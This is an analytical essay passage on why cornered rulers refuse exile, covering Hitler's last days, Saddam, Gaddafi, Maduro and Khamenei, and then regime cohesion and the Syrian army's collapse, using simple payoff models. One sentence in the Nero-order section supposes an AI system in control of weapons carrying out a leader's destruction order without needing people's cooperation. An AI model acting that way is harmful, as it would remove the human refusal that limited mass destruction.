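He was also ill. Weidling saw his arms and legs shaking constantly, and the news site Statement quotes the general as calling him a "living corpse". His doctor had been giving him pills and injections for years. Illness may have made life on the run unappealing, and it would help explain his passivity on 22 April. But Kershaw, who calls him a physical and mental wreck, adds that he pulled himself together afterwards and that people in the bunker still obeyed him. He was well enough to make a decision and keep to it for eight days.

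The motives are compatible, and their prominence shifts over time. Herrgesell, who knew only of events up to 22 April, remembered Hitler saying that his death in Berlin would be the greatest service he could render to the nation's honour. Fear of the Russians dominates the accounts from 29 and 30 April. By then Mohnke, the officer commanding the Chancellery, had told Hitler that he could hold out for a day at most. Honour probably better explains the original decision to stay, while fear became a further reason not to reverse it.

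### An exit nobody offered

Roosevelt and Churchill had announced in January 1943 that they would accept only unconditional surrender. Later that year Roosevelt also asked neutral countries not to shelter Axis leaders. When Hitler died, President Truman told reporters that the two principal war criminals, Hitler and Mussolini, would no longer have to stand trial. Hitler could have tried to escape, but no government able to protect him was promising him his life and liberty.

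An escape is worth much less than a guarantee, and a man can reasonably refuse it even if he cares only about himself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hitler valued a quick death at 0, safety abroad at 20 and capture at −50. An escape that succeeds with probability *q* is then worth

20*q* − 50(1 − *q*),

which is above zero only if *q* is more than 5/7, or about 71%. At anything below that he would prefer to die in Berlin. A guarantee that brought *q* close to 1 would change his mind, so his refusal would have been a refusal of bad odds. If he thought life in exile so disgraceful that it was worth less than death, say −20, no value of *q* would be high enough, and he would have been refusing on principle.

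His behaviour in the last few days fits either set of numbers. By 27 April Berlin had lost both its airfields, and shell craters covered much of the emergency strip in the Tiergarten, the park beside the government quarter. Two days later Soviet troops were in the park. Baur's plane may have had fuel, but its chance of reaching Argentina was surely small.

The refusal of 22 April is better evidence, because leaving Berlin was still practical. Herrgesell's plane took off for Munich at 1:45 the next morning. But in Munich Hitler could only have waited for the Americans, and he later predicted, accurately, that he would be in the same situation there within two weeks. He may have refused to go to southern Germany because it would only have delayed his defeat.

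Hitler's private will is the strongest sign that he would have refused even a real guarantee. He treated losing office as a disgrace worse than death, and any exile would have required him to lose it. His anger at Paulus supports this reading, since Paulus had saved his own life by making the kind of choice a safe exit offers. This is still a prediction about an offer Hitler never received, and it is stronger for April 1945 than for, say, 1943, when he still expected to win. Separating the two kinds of refusal in other leaders would require a wider set of cases.

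### Destruction and restraint

A leader who refuses to save himself may still do great harm. On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply facilities in Germany that the enemy might use, a command later known as the Nero order. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had just sent him a memorandum predicting economic collapse within weeks and asking him to preserve what the population would need to live.

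According to a letter that Speer addressed to Hitler ten days later, Hitler answered that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too. He said there was no need to preserve what Germans would need for even the most primitive existence, because the nation had proved itself the weaker and the future belonged to the stronger people of the east. The order gave a military reason, that the retreating enemy would leave only scorched earth in any territory Germany recovered. The evidence for the darker motive therefore depends on Speer, who later used his opposition to the order in his defence at Nuremberg. His letter is still better evidence than a memoir, because he could hardly have hoped to mislead Hitler about what Hitler had said.

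Speer went round the country persuading generals, regional party leaders and factory managers to do as little as possible. On 30 March he got Hitler to sign a decree that put his ministry in charge of the demolitions and let it disable factories instead of destroying them. Many owners and local officials had no wish to blow up their own towns, and the Allied advance left them little time, so the outcome was less Speer's own achievement than his accounts suggest. Weidling found in late April that nobody had prepared Berlin's bridges for demolition. The organisation responsible, which the translation of his account calls "Schpur" (probably a garbled "Speer"), had taken the explosives with it when it evacuated the city. He does not say whether it did so on purpose.

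Until the last weeks, Hitler was gambling for resurrection, continuing the war in the hope that new weapons would turn it or that his enemies would fall out. Germany launched flying bombs against Britain from June 1944 and long-range rockets from September, and it was building jet fighters and a new type of submarine. All of these came too late or in too small numbers to change the result. In April 1944 Hitler told Weidling and other officers that capitalist and communist countries could not cooperate successfully for long. On average, 300,000 to 400,000 German soldiers and civilians died each month between the summer of 1944 and May 1945, according to German History in Documents and Images. Hitler no longer cared about a split among the Allies when Ribbentrop reported one on 22 April 1945.

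Hitler never used tabun, a nerve agent that kills in tiny doses, although German factories had made roughly 12,000 tonnes of it and the Allies had no equivalent. Historians give several reasons. Allied bombers could have retaliated with mustard gas against German cities, which had little protection. Otto Ambros, a chemist at the company that made tabun, had wrongly told Hitler in 1943 that other countries could probably make it too. By the time Hitler's situation was desperate, Germany had also lost the air power needed to use the gas on a large scale. Some writers add that a gas attack had temporarily blinded him in 1918, though how much this influenced him is guesswork.

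Speer testified at Nuremberg that Goebbels, Bormann and Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labour organisation, wanted to use gas, and that sensible army officers thought it insane because of the retaliation it would bring. Fear of retaliation is a convincing explanation for Hitler's restraint in 1943 or 1944, but a less convincing one for March 1945, when he was ordering the destruction of Germany's own factories. By then he may have held back because gas could not win the war, because few commanders would have cooperated, or from habit, and the evidence does not show which. His example counts against the assumption that a leader with nothing left to lose will use every weapon he has.

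### Orders that needed other people

Hitler could decide alone to die in Berlin, but he depended on others to keep fighting, and they began to stop within hours of his death. When Weidling reached the bunker early that evening, Goebbels, Bormann and General Hans Krebs, the army's chief of staff, told him they had been trying for about two hours to contact the Soviet command about a ceasefire. Goebbels still insisted on upholding Hitler's ban on surrendering the city and hoped for a separate peace with Stalin. Weidling surrendered Berlin on 2 May.

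On the evening of 30 April, Dönitz received a message in northern Germany naming him as Hitler's successor. He met Keitel and Jodl, and according to Bradsher's *Hunting Hitler Part VI*, they discussed offering an immediate armistice. Eight days earlier, Keitel had been urging Hitler to fight on. Dönitz, a loyal Nazi, arranged partial surrenders in the west but kept fighting in the east for another week, mainly, he said, to save Germans from the Soviets. This suggests that the refusal to capitulate was largely Hitler's own. It is weaker evidence of what the same men would have done in 1944, since by May 1945 they had almost nothing left to fight with.

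Fear was one reason they had waited for Hitler to die before stopping. He had ordered Weidling's execution on 23 April because of a false rumour, then cancelled it and promoted him. Loyalty was another reason. Kershaw told Rees that nobody in the bunker could disobey Hitler's orders, even at the end. Göring and Himmler did try to take over, but in Kershaw's view they thought Hitler had abdicated.

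Subordinates chose which of Hitler's last orders to obey. They burned his body, as he had asked, while Soviet shells were falling on the garden. But on the morning of 30 April, Weidling and his commanders had agreed that Hitler's permission to break out in "small groups" could cover whole units under their own officers, which Weidling admitted was contrary to the order. A few devoted men with petrol could burn a body, but destroying a country's industry required the cooperation of thousands of people who expected to go on living there. A leader who could give such an order directly to an AI system in control of the weapons would depend much less on people's cooperation.

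Hitler's instruction to continue the war never reached Dönitz, his appointed successor. Three couriers left the bunker with copies of Hitler's testament on 29 April, but the war was over by the time they reached the western zones, and they gave up. Dönitz had assumed that Hitler appointed him so that an officer could end the war. He learned what the testament said the following winter.

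## How can a refusal on principle be told from the refusal of a bad offer?

A leader who refuses to leave on principle would stay however much the personal terms improved. Outsiders cannot directly observe his reason. They see only that he stayed, and he may have done so because the terms were poor, because he distrusted the people offering them, or because he expected to win. Hitler's case is hard to classify partly because nobody made him an offer. Other leaders received offers, or at least heard of them, and four tests help to tell which of them refused on principle.

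### Four tests

A refusal can be evidence of principle only if the leader had a real offer from someone able to keep it. A leader who turns down a rumour, or a promise from a host that cannot protect him, might still accept a good offer.

If a leader bargains for money, an amnesty or a different country of exile, that suggests he objects to the terms of the offer and not to leaving itself. But he may also be talking to gain time, so bargaining is stronger evidence if his demands shrink as his position gets worse.

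A ruler's refusal may depend on whether he still expects to win. If he thinks he will probably survive in office, he may turn down even a perfectly reliable host, and someone would first have to convince him that he was losing. If his chances are poorer, he may refuse only because he doubts the host. Neither ruler is refusing on principle, because a ruler who did so would stay even with no chance of survival in office.

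One test is whether the ruler's private conduct matched his public vows. A ruler risks little by giving speeches about dying at his post. His secret messages to the enemy are better evidence because they could ruin him if his officers found out.

The best evidence of a refusal on principle would come from a leader who had a sound offer, made no counter-offer, knew he was beaten and told his closest aides the same thing he told crowds. If he still expected to win, his refusal is only weak evidence of principle, though it is not evidence against it.

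### Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi

On 22 February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush discussed Saddam Hussein's possible exile with the Spanish prime minister, José María Aznar. A Spanish newspaper published the record of their conversation in 2007, and Informed Comment (2007) translated it into English. In *Saddam 'ready to walk away for $1bn'*, Doyle (2007) reports that Bush said the Egyptians were talking to Saddam, who seemed open to exile if he could take a billion dollars and whatever information he wanted about weapons of mass destruction.

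Saddam reportedly named terms for leaving, and a man who names terms is not refusing on principle. But the evidence reached Aznar third-hand, from Saddam through the Egyptians and Bush, and Saddam may have been playing for time.

The offer was weak. According to ZNetwork, when Aznar asked whether exile would come with a guarantee, Bush said it would not and called Saddam a thief, a terrorist and a war criminal. Reuters' *Bush Thought Saddam was Prepared to Flee* adds that Bush raised the possibility of an assassination. The translator at Informed Comment concludes that Bush had a deal available and refused to pursue it. That goes too far, since nobody had tested whether Saddam would honour the reported terms. It is fair to say, though, that Washington did little to find out. On 17 March Bush publicly gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, without promising them immunity.

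Saddam probably also misjudged the danger. George Piro, the FBI agent who interrogated him in 2004, later said that Saddam had expected a few days of air strikes like those of 1998, which he had survived. Saddam kept his vow to stay in Iraq, but he did not choose death over capture. When American soldiers found him in a hole near Tikrit in December 2003, he did not use the pistol he had with him.

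Gaddafi is a better candidate for a refusal on principle. In February 2011, days after the Libyan uprising began, he said on television that he would die a martyr in his own country. Several states offered him refuge, but the United Nations Security Council had referred Libya to the International Criminal Court in February, and the court issued a warrant for his arrest in June. This fits Krcmaric's view in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) that no safe exit was open to Gaddafi.

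That explains why a cautious man might have refused, but there is little sign that Gaddafi tried to improve the terms. In April he accepted an African Union ceasefire plan that did not require him to go. In the spring he could reasonably have hoped to survive, but hardly after rebels took Tripoli in August. He went to Sirte, near his birthplace, and rebels killed him there in October as his convoy tried to leave the city. Mansour Dhao, a security chief who was with him, told reporters after being captured that he and others had repeatedly advised Gaddafi to give up power or leave the country, and that Gaddafi would not consider it. As a prisoner, Dhao had a reason to make himself look sensible, but if his account is true, Gaddafi refused as firmly in private as he did in public.

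### Nicolás Maduro's negotiations

Nicolás Maduro, president of Venezuela from 2013, left a much fuller record. The United States had indicted him in 2020 on drug-trafficking charges and was offering $50 million for information leading to his arrest. From late August 2025 it assembled a fleet in the Caribbean. He was defiant in public, but for most of that year his government was discussing his departure.

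The Miami Herald's *Venezuelan leaders offered U.S. a path to stay in power without Maduro* reports that Qatari mediators took two proposals to Washington, both with Maduro's approval. Under the April proposal, he would have stepped down in favour of his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, and stayed in Venezuela with guarantees of his safety. American companies would have gained access to oil and minerals, and American prosecutors would have dropped the charges against him. Under the September proposal, he would have been free to seek exile in Qatar or Turkey while Rodríguez and a retired general led a transition. Kurmanaev, Barnes and Turkewitz reported in The New York Times that Venezuelan officials also spent months offering Washington a dominant stake in the country's oil.

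An Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado describes a less generous plan, under which Maduro would have left after three years and Rodríguez would have served the rest of his term. The White House rejected it. When these stories appeared in October, Maduro ridiculed them as an attempt to divide Venezuelans, and Rodríguez called the plan fake.

Donald Trump and Maduro spoke by phone for less than fifteen minutes on 21 November. Baird Maritime's *Trump rejected Maduro requests on call. Options narrow for Venezuela leader*, a Reuters report based on four people briefed on the call, gives Maduro's terms. He was willing to leave if he and his family received a full amnesty, including an end to American sanctions and to a case at the International Criminal Court. He also wanted the United States to lift sanctions on more than 100 officials and let Rodríguez run an interim government until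 new elections.

Trump refused most of Maduro's requests but gave him a week to leave with his family for any destination. Two days after the call, the businessman Joesley Batista visited Maduro in Caracas to try to persuade him to accept, according to Newsroom Panama's *Brazil Billionaire Flew to Venezuela to Urge Maduro to Step Down*. Maduro let the deadline pass. The following Monday he swore "absolute loyalty" to the Venezuelan people in front of a crowd, while his administration was asking for another call with Trump.

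Maduro received a last round of offers at Christmas. Turkish Minute's *US senator backs reports Maduro was offered exile in Turkey before raid* summarises a New York Times account in which Washington told him around 23 December to give up power and go to Turkey. He refused, and Trump authorised the attack two days later. On 24 December, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, told the American ambassador that Russia would take Maduro in. NDTV's *Nicolas Maduro Rejected Asylum Offers While US Planned His Capture*, drawing on a Washington Post investigation, quotes a person familiar with the proposal as saying that Maduro could have enjoyed his money and that Vladimir Putin would have guaranteed his security.

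American forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Trump said Maduro was trying to reach a steel-reinforced room and could not close the door in time, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026).

### How good were the offers?

Trump could let a plane leave Caracas, but a week's safe passage is not an amnesty. Maduro would still have faced an American indictment abroad, with a reward offered for his arrest. Trump also had no power to end a case at the International Criminal Court, which the United States has never joined.

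It is unclear whether Turkey had agreed to receive Maduro. A few days after the capture, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that Turkey had received no such proposal, Hispanatolia reports. Erdoğan had called Maduro his brother, and may not have wanted to seem part of an American plan to remove him. Or Washington may have suggested Turkey to Maduro without asking Ankara. In that case both accounts are true, and Maduro turned down a refuge that Turkey had not yet promised.

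Russia was a more plausible protector, but accounts disagree about who turned its offer down. InfoVaticana's *Parolin sought a negotiated way out for Maduro before the U.S. intervention* (2026) and NDTV both say that Maduro did. Infobae's *Un informe de inteligencia revela que Nicolás Maduro ignoró una alerta militar* (2026) cites a leaked intelligence report that says Washington rejected the idea because Trump insisted on trying Maduro in the United States. The leaked report refers to contacts after the capture and repeats press stories, so it is not a contemporary record. But Trump said on the day of the raid that he had vetoed a deal with Maduro. Two weeks later, in the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Confirms It Tried to Mediate With Maduro to Avoid Military Intervention*, Parolin confirmed that the Vatican had tried and failed to reach an agreement, but he did not say whose refusal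 had been decisive.

### Why did Maduro stay?

The best-supported explanation is that Maduro thought Washington was bluffing. According to NDTV, he believed the November call had gone well and calculated that he could survive until the next elections. TheWrap's *Maduro’s ‘Regular Public Dancing’ Was a Factor in Trump’s Decision to Strike*, citing The New York Times, says that his cheerful dancing on state television convinced some American officials he was mocking their threats. According to Infobae's leaked report, when the defence minister warned him on 28 December of a possible attack, Maduro answered that intermediaries had assured him there would be no military action against him or his family. Two senior colleagues supported him, and the report suggests they did so because people in the regime were already negotiating with Washington about what would follow his removal. This account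 may be hindsight or score-settling.

A rival account concerns Maduro's money. IntelliNews' *Russia offered Maduro asylum via Vatican before US capture, sources say* (2026) cites sources who say he worried about his life in exile and about losing control of assets abroad. He demanded complete immunity and a comfortable standard of living, and did not get them. Bashar al-Assad was a discouraging example. According to the same article, he lives in Russia in isolation, effectively confined.

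Maduro and the American government distrusted each other. *'He could have left Venezuela'* (Sharma, 2026) reports Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, as saying that Maduro had received very generous offers but had made a career of breaking deals and buying time. Maduro's distrust has to be inferred from his insistence on ending every legal case first. He would have had less need to insist on this if he had trusted Trump's word.

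Maduro might have hoped that Rodríguez would protect him, but her government did little for him after his capture. She called the capture a kidnapping on the day it happened, but Primera (2026), in *Venezuela confirms it did not seek Nicolás Maduro’s release or request immunity*, reports a filing in which American prosecutors say that Venezuela has never claimed immunity for him. The United States had just attacked her capital, so her conduct may not show what she would have done after a voluntary handover. It does suggest that a promise of safety from his allies was less reliable than he may have supposed.

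These explanations are compatible, and none of them requires Maduro to have acted on principle. The main evidence that he did is his public statements and his refusal of safe passage for his whole family, which a man who was merely frightened might have accepted. *Son of Maduro Utilizes Father's Last Interview Before Capture to Support U.S* (Navarro, 2026) describes an interview from 31 December in which Maduro called a new colonial model unacceptable. In the same interview, he also offered Washington talks on drug trafficking and said American companies could invest in oil whenever and however they wanted.

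Rubio's suspicion that Maduro was only buying time deserves some weight, especially given the three-year plan. But between April and November Maduro's position moved from staying in Venezuela to leaving it, as one would expect if he were bargaining in earnest. Washington later accepted much of what he had proposed for the country, since it worked with Rodríguez as interim president and announced a large oil agreement with her in August 2026. The largest remaining difference was over what would happen to Maduro and his officials. Better terms might well have resolved that difference if he had also believed that the alternative was a raid.

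### Ali Khamenei

Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader from 1989, cannot yet be placed in either category. In January 2026, during mass protests, The Times of London reported that he planned to flee to Moscow with his family and up to twenty aides if the security forces deserted or failed to put down the unrest. All Israel News' *Khamenei plans to flee Iran for Russia in event protests threaten collapse* relays the story, which came from an anonymous intelligence source, and quotes Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at an Israeli research institute. Zimmt said that the same report appears during every wave of protest, and he thought it unlikely that a man in his late eighties would leave.

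The reported plan, if it existed, was only for use after a collapse, and preparing for a collapse is different from accepting an offer. There is no good public evidence that Moscow had promised him anything or that he had asked it to. American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, before any such collapse. His death at home is therefore not evidence that he had refused to leave, although his supporters can easily present it that way.

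### How many refusals could better terms have reversed?

| Leader | Real offer? | Bargained over leaving? | Expected to survive in power? | Private conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein | No firm guarantee | Reportedly, through Egypt | Probably | Reported terms contradict his public defiance |
| Muammar Gaddafi | Refuge, with doubtful protection | No good evidence | At first, but hardly after August 2011 | Matched his vows, if Dhao is right |
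| Nicolás Maduro | Safe passage, but no amnesty | Yes, repeatedly | Apparently | Contradicted his vows |
| Ali Khamenei | None known | None known | Unknown | Disputed report of an escape plan |

Only three of these men are on record as refusing an offer, and none of them clearly refused on principle. Better terms would probably have had a fair chance of persuading Maduro and some chance of persuading Saddam, if someone had first convinced each of them that he was about to lose. Gaddafi would probably have refused better terms by autumn 2011, though he might have accepted them in March if a host could have protected him from prosecution.

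This group is small and unrepresentative, and "better terms" covers more than a leader's own safety. Maduro asked for relief for over 100 officials as well as himself. According to InfoVaticana, Parolin believed that Maduro had been ready to leave after the disputed July 2024 election, but that hardliners around him who feared reprisals had talked him out of it. Even a perfect personal guarantee might therefore have failed, although he had no principled objection to leaving.

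### Why leaders pose as immovable

A ruler who is willing to leave has good reasons to hide it. The other side may offer more if it thinks he will never go. An even stronger reason is that officers who suspect he plans to leave will start looking for their own way out, and he may then lose his position before he has secured his terms. American pressure on Venezuela seemed designed to exploit this, since analysts quoted in the Sentinel Colorado thought its purpose was to split Maduro from his generals. Maduro had to deny the reports that he planned to leave, whether or not they were true.

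A leader's enemies may also prefer to describe him as immovable. A government that has just gone to war can defend its decision more easily if the other leader rejected every reasonable alternative. The day after the raid, Rubio stressed how generous the American offers had been, but he didn't explain how they compared with what Maduro had asked for.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 embattled leaders would refuse any exit, and that all 20 publicly vow to die at their posts. If 60 of the other 80 make the same vow because it is useful, an observer who believes every vow will count 80 refusals on principle instead of 20. Hearing a vow should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that a particular leader would refuse any exit only from 20% to 25%.

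Secret bargaining is much more informative than public speeches. Suppose that 60 of the 80 flexible leaders bargain privately, along with 4 of the 20 immovable ones who want to gain time. Only 4 of the 64 who bargain, or about 6%, are then immovable, compared with 16 of the 36 who do not, or about 44%. Unfortunately, these conversations usually stay secret until the leader has fallen, if they come out at all.

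A pretended refusal on principle can also become partly real. A ruler who has sworn for months that he will never abandon his country makes exile more humiliating and gives his followers more reason to treat him as a traitor if he goes. Each new vow may help him get a better offer, but it also makes any offer worth less to him.

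## What if a whole ruling group expects to suffer together?

The officials for whom Maduro sought relief had reason to care whether Washington agreed, because his flight to Turkey or Russia would have left most of them in Caracas. Shared fate is the expectation among a regime's members, or the community it draws on, that they will all be punished together if it falls. A leader's exile may leave that fear in place, as it would have for Germany's landowners in 1917.

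### What the leader leaves behind

The simplest problem is that there are too few places in exile for a whole ruling group. A host government can easily shelter one family, and Ali Khamenei's escape plan, according to a disputed report, included relatives and up to twenty aides. But Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who protect the clerical regime and are separate from the regular army, have more than 600,000 active and reserve personnel, according to *The Iran War*, an overview from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Even if Russia took the top few hundred commanders, nearly everyone else would still be in Iran when a new government took over.

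Many of those left behind may share the leader's guilt, because a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs officers to pass on the order and men to carry it out. According to an unnamed senior official cited by Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, the forces that helped suppress the Iranian protests of January 2026 included the Guards, their Basij militia and units linked to the Quds Force, the Guards' arm for operations abroad. If that is right, people throughout the organisation share responsibility for the crackdown. They would still be responsible after the ruler left, and the victims' families might then have only his subordinates to pursue.

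An officer's livelihood is also hard to take abroad. A dictator can move money out of the country in advance, but a colonel's comfortable life usually depends on his salary and the favours he can extract through his rank. Foreign armies are unlikely to hire him, so even with a visa he might end up poor.

Finally, revenge may fall on people who never served the regime. If a ruler has promoted men from his own sect or region, his victims may blame everyone in it. Visas for all the officers would not protect their parents or villages, so an officer who could escape may still think he has to fight.

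### Officers who can return to the barracks

These fears are much stronger in some regimes than in others. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) sorted 163 authoritarian regimes by who controlled access to power. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who rules, and in a single-party regime, a party organisation does. In a personalist regime, office and its rewards depend mostly on one man. He may be an officer or lead a party, but neither the military nor the party can restrain him.

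Geddes argues that most professional officers care more about the survival and unity of the army than about governing. If governing starts to split the army, they would rather give up power. As a group, they have in effect a safe exit at home, since all but the most senior can usually go back to the barracks with their careers intact, and a nervous new government may even raise their pay.

The friends, relatives and allies around a personalist ruler have nothing comparable. Geddes draws on Bratton and van de Walle's research on African regimes, which found that these insiders owe their income to the ruler, share in his corruption and have no political base of their own, so they can only "sink or swim" with the regime.

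Her figures for how long regimes last partly support this account.

| Type of regime | Average length of rule, for regimes that had ended | Share that ended in an average five-year period |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 years | 35% |
| Personalist | 15.1 years | 20% |
| Single-party | 22.7 years | 8% |

Military regimes gave up power soonest, as one would expect if their members had the least to fear. But single-party regimes lasted longest, and Geddes attributes this to the advantages of holding office together, not to fear. A regime's long survival is therefore poor evidence that its members are afraid, and the way it ends is more informative. Military rulers usually negotiated their departure. Personalist regimes most often ended in a coup, and uprisings, insurgencies, assassinations or invasions contributed to the fall of more than half of them.

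A personalist ruler's circle also has good reason to think it cannot survive without him. Of the 51 personalist regimes in Geddes's data, only four lasted more than a short time after the dictator died or lost power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, extended the data to 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010. They found that dictatorships overall outlasted the fall of a dictator about half the time, but that in personalist ones, leaders and regimes fell at similar rates. Offering such a ruler exile is therefore close to offering to end the regime, and his subordinates will probably see it that way.

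Members of the group might still exaggerate the danger. Geddes observed in 1999 that no democratic government had prosecuted more than a few people for crimes committed under an earlier dictatorship, whether or not it had promised an amnesty, and that most had prosecuted nobody. An ordinary officer who expects democracy to follow is not very likely to go to prison.

Members of a personalist regime can't count on democracy following its collapse. Only 16% of the personalist regimes that broke down were replaced by stable democracies, while 49% were replaced by new authoritarian regimes. Geddes and colleagues found that even after a transition to democracy, only 36% of ousted personalist leaders escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 16% after a transition to another dictatorship. The figures on exile, prison and death cover only leaders, and the risk for a colonel or a police chief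 is presumably lower. They also leave out revenge by neighbours and militias.

### Armies built around one community

Some rulers deliberately make their soldiers' safety depend on the regime. *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (McLauchlin, 2010) compares this strategy with rewarding and punishing soldiers individually. Under the second approach, soldiers have to keep judging whether the ruler will stay in power long enough to reward or punish them. If a rebellion makes him look weak, some soldiers leave, which weakens him further and leads more to leave, so the expectation that he will fall can cause his fall.

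Alternatively, a ruler can favour one ethnic or religious group and treat membership of it as a sign of loyalty. Soldiers from the favoured group then have little reason to change sides, because the rebels may well treat them as enemies whatever they do. Soldiers from other groups risk little by defecting. McLauchlin expects a rebellion by an excluded group to cause defections among soldiers from that group but not among those from the favoured one.

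His cases are Syria, Jordan and Iran. The shah's generals declared the Iranian army neutral in February 1979 and his government fell, whereas the Syrian army crushed an uprising by the Muslim Brotherhood in 1982. Iraq's army split in a similar way during the uprisings of 1991. An estimated 200,000 to 300,000 soldiers deserted or changed sides, including many Kurdish units and some Shia ones, but most Sunni units stayed loyal to Saddam Hussein, who was also Sunni.

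Syria after 2011 is another test case. The Assad family are Alawites, a religious minority that makes up about 10% of a mainly Sunni country, according to UN News (2025). Because the army relied on conscription, most of its soldiers were Sunnis, but an analysis in War on the Rocks describes its best-equipped and most dependable units as markedly Alawite. The Doha Institute's *Why Most Syrian Officers Remain Loyal to Assad* reports that the vast majority of senior officers were still loyal two years into the uprising. Lower ranks deserted in large numbers, and some joined the rebels. Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler (2015) concluded that these desertions helped start the armed rebellion but did not critically weaken the army.

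This fits McLauchlin's prediction, but sect may not be the whole explanation. Officers had much more money to lose than conscripts, so rank and wealth could account for some of the pattern. Albrecht has also studied Bahrain, where a Sunni monarchy faced mass protests in 2011 and no soldiers defected. Many scholars attribute this to the army's Sunni membership. According to the American University in Cairo, Albrecht attributes it mainly to the army's complicated organisation and the close watch its commanders kept on their men. If he is right, an army can hold together without a shared fear of massacre.

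### What happened to the Alawites

Assad's government collapsed on 8 December 2024, and he reached safety in Russia. The next day, the rebel command announced an amnesty for conscripts. The new authorities also opened centres where members of the old security forces could hand in their weapons and "settle" their status. Local officials said 83,000 people did so in Latakia governorate and 40,000 in Tartus, both on the coast, where Alawites are most numerous.

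These figures come from the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria's *Violations against civilians in the coastal and western-central regions* (2025), which also gives the fullest account of what followed. Some former soldiers stayed away from the centres because they feared retribution. Others joined armed groups loyal to the old government, and the commission estimates that these groups had thousands of fighters. In January 2025, attackers executed civilians in the interior, and reports of revenge killings became frequent.

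The immediate trigger for the massacres was an arrest operation that the interim government began on 6 March. Fighters loyal to the old government responded by killing, wounding or capturing hundreds of the interim government's men. Members of government forces and private individuals then attacked Alawite communities across a wide area, murdering and torturing people and looting and burning homes. The interim government had largely regained control by 10 March.

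About 1,400 people, most of them civilians, reportedly died, including about 100 women. A national inquiry appointed by the interim president counted at least 1,426 dead, while Ahram Online's *UN commission finds violence against Syria Alawites likely included 'war crimes'* (2025) mentions a war monitor's figure of more than 1,700. The UN commission interviewed more than 200 victims and witnesses and visited the area in June. It found that the killings followed a systematic pattern in many places but found no evidence that the government had planned or ordered them. Retaliatory attacks were continuing when it finished its report in August.

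The old government's loyalists attacked first, but their attack does not explain the killings in January, and most of the people who died in March were not fighters. The commission also says both sides committed acts that were likely war crimes. It says the wider violence happened because the new government had not made clear how it would deal with past crimes and had too few forces to police the country. The new government had also just taken in factions with long records of abuse.

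The absence of an official plan is not very reassuring for a threatened community, because it suggests that a new government can sincerely promise not to take revenge and still fail to stop its followers from doing so. Assad's exile did not protect anyone on the coast. Amnesty did not reliably protect those who accepted it either. The national inquiry reported that the dead included some former soldiers who had settled their status.

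### Why the army did not fight to the end

Alawite soldiers therefore had good reason to fear a rebel victory, but shared fear was evidently not enough to make them fight together. The army dissolved in December 2024 during a rebel offensive that took less than two weeks, and even its Alawite core did not make a last stand. The registrations in Latakia and Tartus suggest that a great many men in the Alawite heartland laid down their arms, although the commission does not say how many of them were Alawites.

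A soldier cannot choose whether his whole army will fight. He can only choose whether he will, and his own decision may make hardly any difference to the result. Imagine an officer for whom staying at his post is worth 10 if the regime survives and −100 if it falls. If he deserts and it survives, the regime will punish him, which costs him 50. If he deserts and it falls, the victors will treat him somewhat better than a man who fought on, so he loses *D*, which is less than 100. These values are invented. If *h* is the chance that the regime survives, staying is worth

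10*h* − 100(1 − *h*),

and deserting is worth

−50*h* − *D*(1 − *h*).

He should stay if

*h* > (100 − *D*)/(160 − *D*).

If *D* is 20, he will stay only if he thinks the regime has more than a 57% chance of surviving. If *D* is 90 because the victors regard everyone from his community as guilty, he will stay if he thinks that chance is above 14%. McLauchlin makes essentially the same point about ethnic preference. A man who gains little safety by deserting will stay through many defeats that would make other soldiers leave.

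Now suppose that the regime's fall would also bring revenge on his relatives and village, a further loss to him of *S*. They would suffer it whether he had stayed or deserted. The expected loss, *S*(1 − *h*), is therefore subtracted from the value of both choices, and the threshold does not change, however large *S* is. He may be terrified for his people and still desert, because staying would not save them.

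A general's choice, by contrast, can change the outcome. If his desertion would lower the regime's chance of survival by 20 percentage points and he values his community's loss at 500, staying is worth an extra 100 to him. This may partly explain why senior Syrian officers stayed loyal for so long while their men deserted. But the officers were also richer and more deeply involved in the regime's crimes, so their loyalty doesn't prove that they were thinking of their community.

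Each man's estimate of *h* depends mainly on what he expects the others to do. He stays if he thinks his colleagues will stay, because the regime then looks safe, but if he thinks they are about to run, he has reason to run first. The same army, with the same fears, can therefore hold together for years or collapse in days. When *D* is high, a collapse is harder to start but may be more sudden, because by the time one officer gives up, most of the others will have almost as much reason to.

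Geddes describes the same dependence on other people's choices in her analysis of coups. In an example with invented payoffs, a minority of officers who want to seize power get 5 if the whole army joins them, 4 if everyone stays in the barracks and −20 if they try it alone. Their decision therefore depends more on what they expect the rest of the army to do than on what they want. During Spain's attempted coup of 1981, many officers sympathised with the plotters and would probably have joined them. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders to say that he would resist. Some obeyed him out of loyalty, while others stayed out because they concluded from his opposition that most of their colleagues would too.

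In Syria, by contrast, the remaining soldiers learned as each city fell that other units were not fighting. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had helped Assad earlier in the war, so nobody could expect a rescue. Geddes had warned that a personalist regime is in danger once it can no longer pay its soldiers, and Syrian conscripts earned very little. McLauchlin had also come somewhat closer to expecting such an outcome in later research, described in Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II*. He found that regimes well protected against coups can still lose their armies when a personal ruler falters or foreign support ends. However, he was writing about soldiers who break away to start civil wars, and most of Assad's went home.

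Without good interviews with the men who left, it is hard to know how much each of these causes contributed. But any explanation has to account for the fact that people who expected terrible treatment did not unite to defend the regime. A minority later began a small insurgency against the new government, and their attack in March helped bring on the revenge that others had feared.

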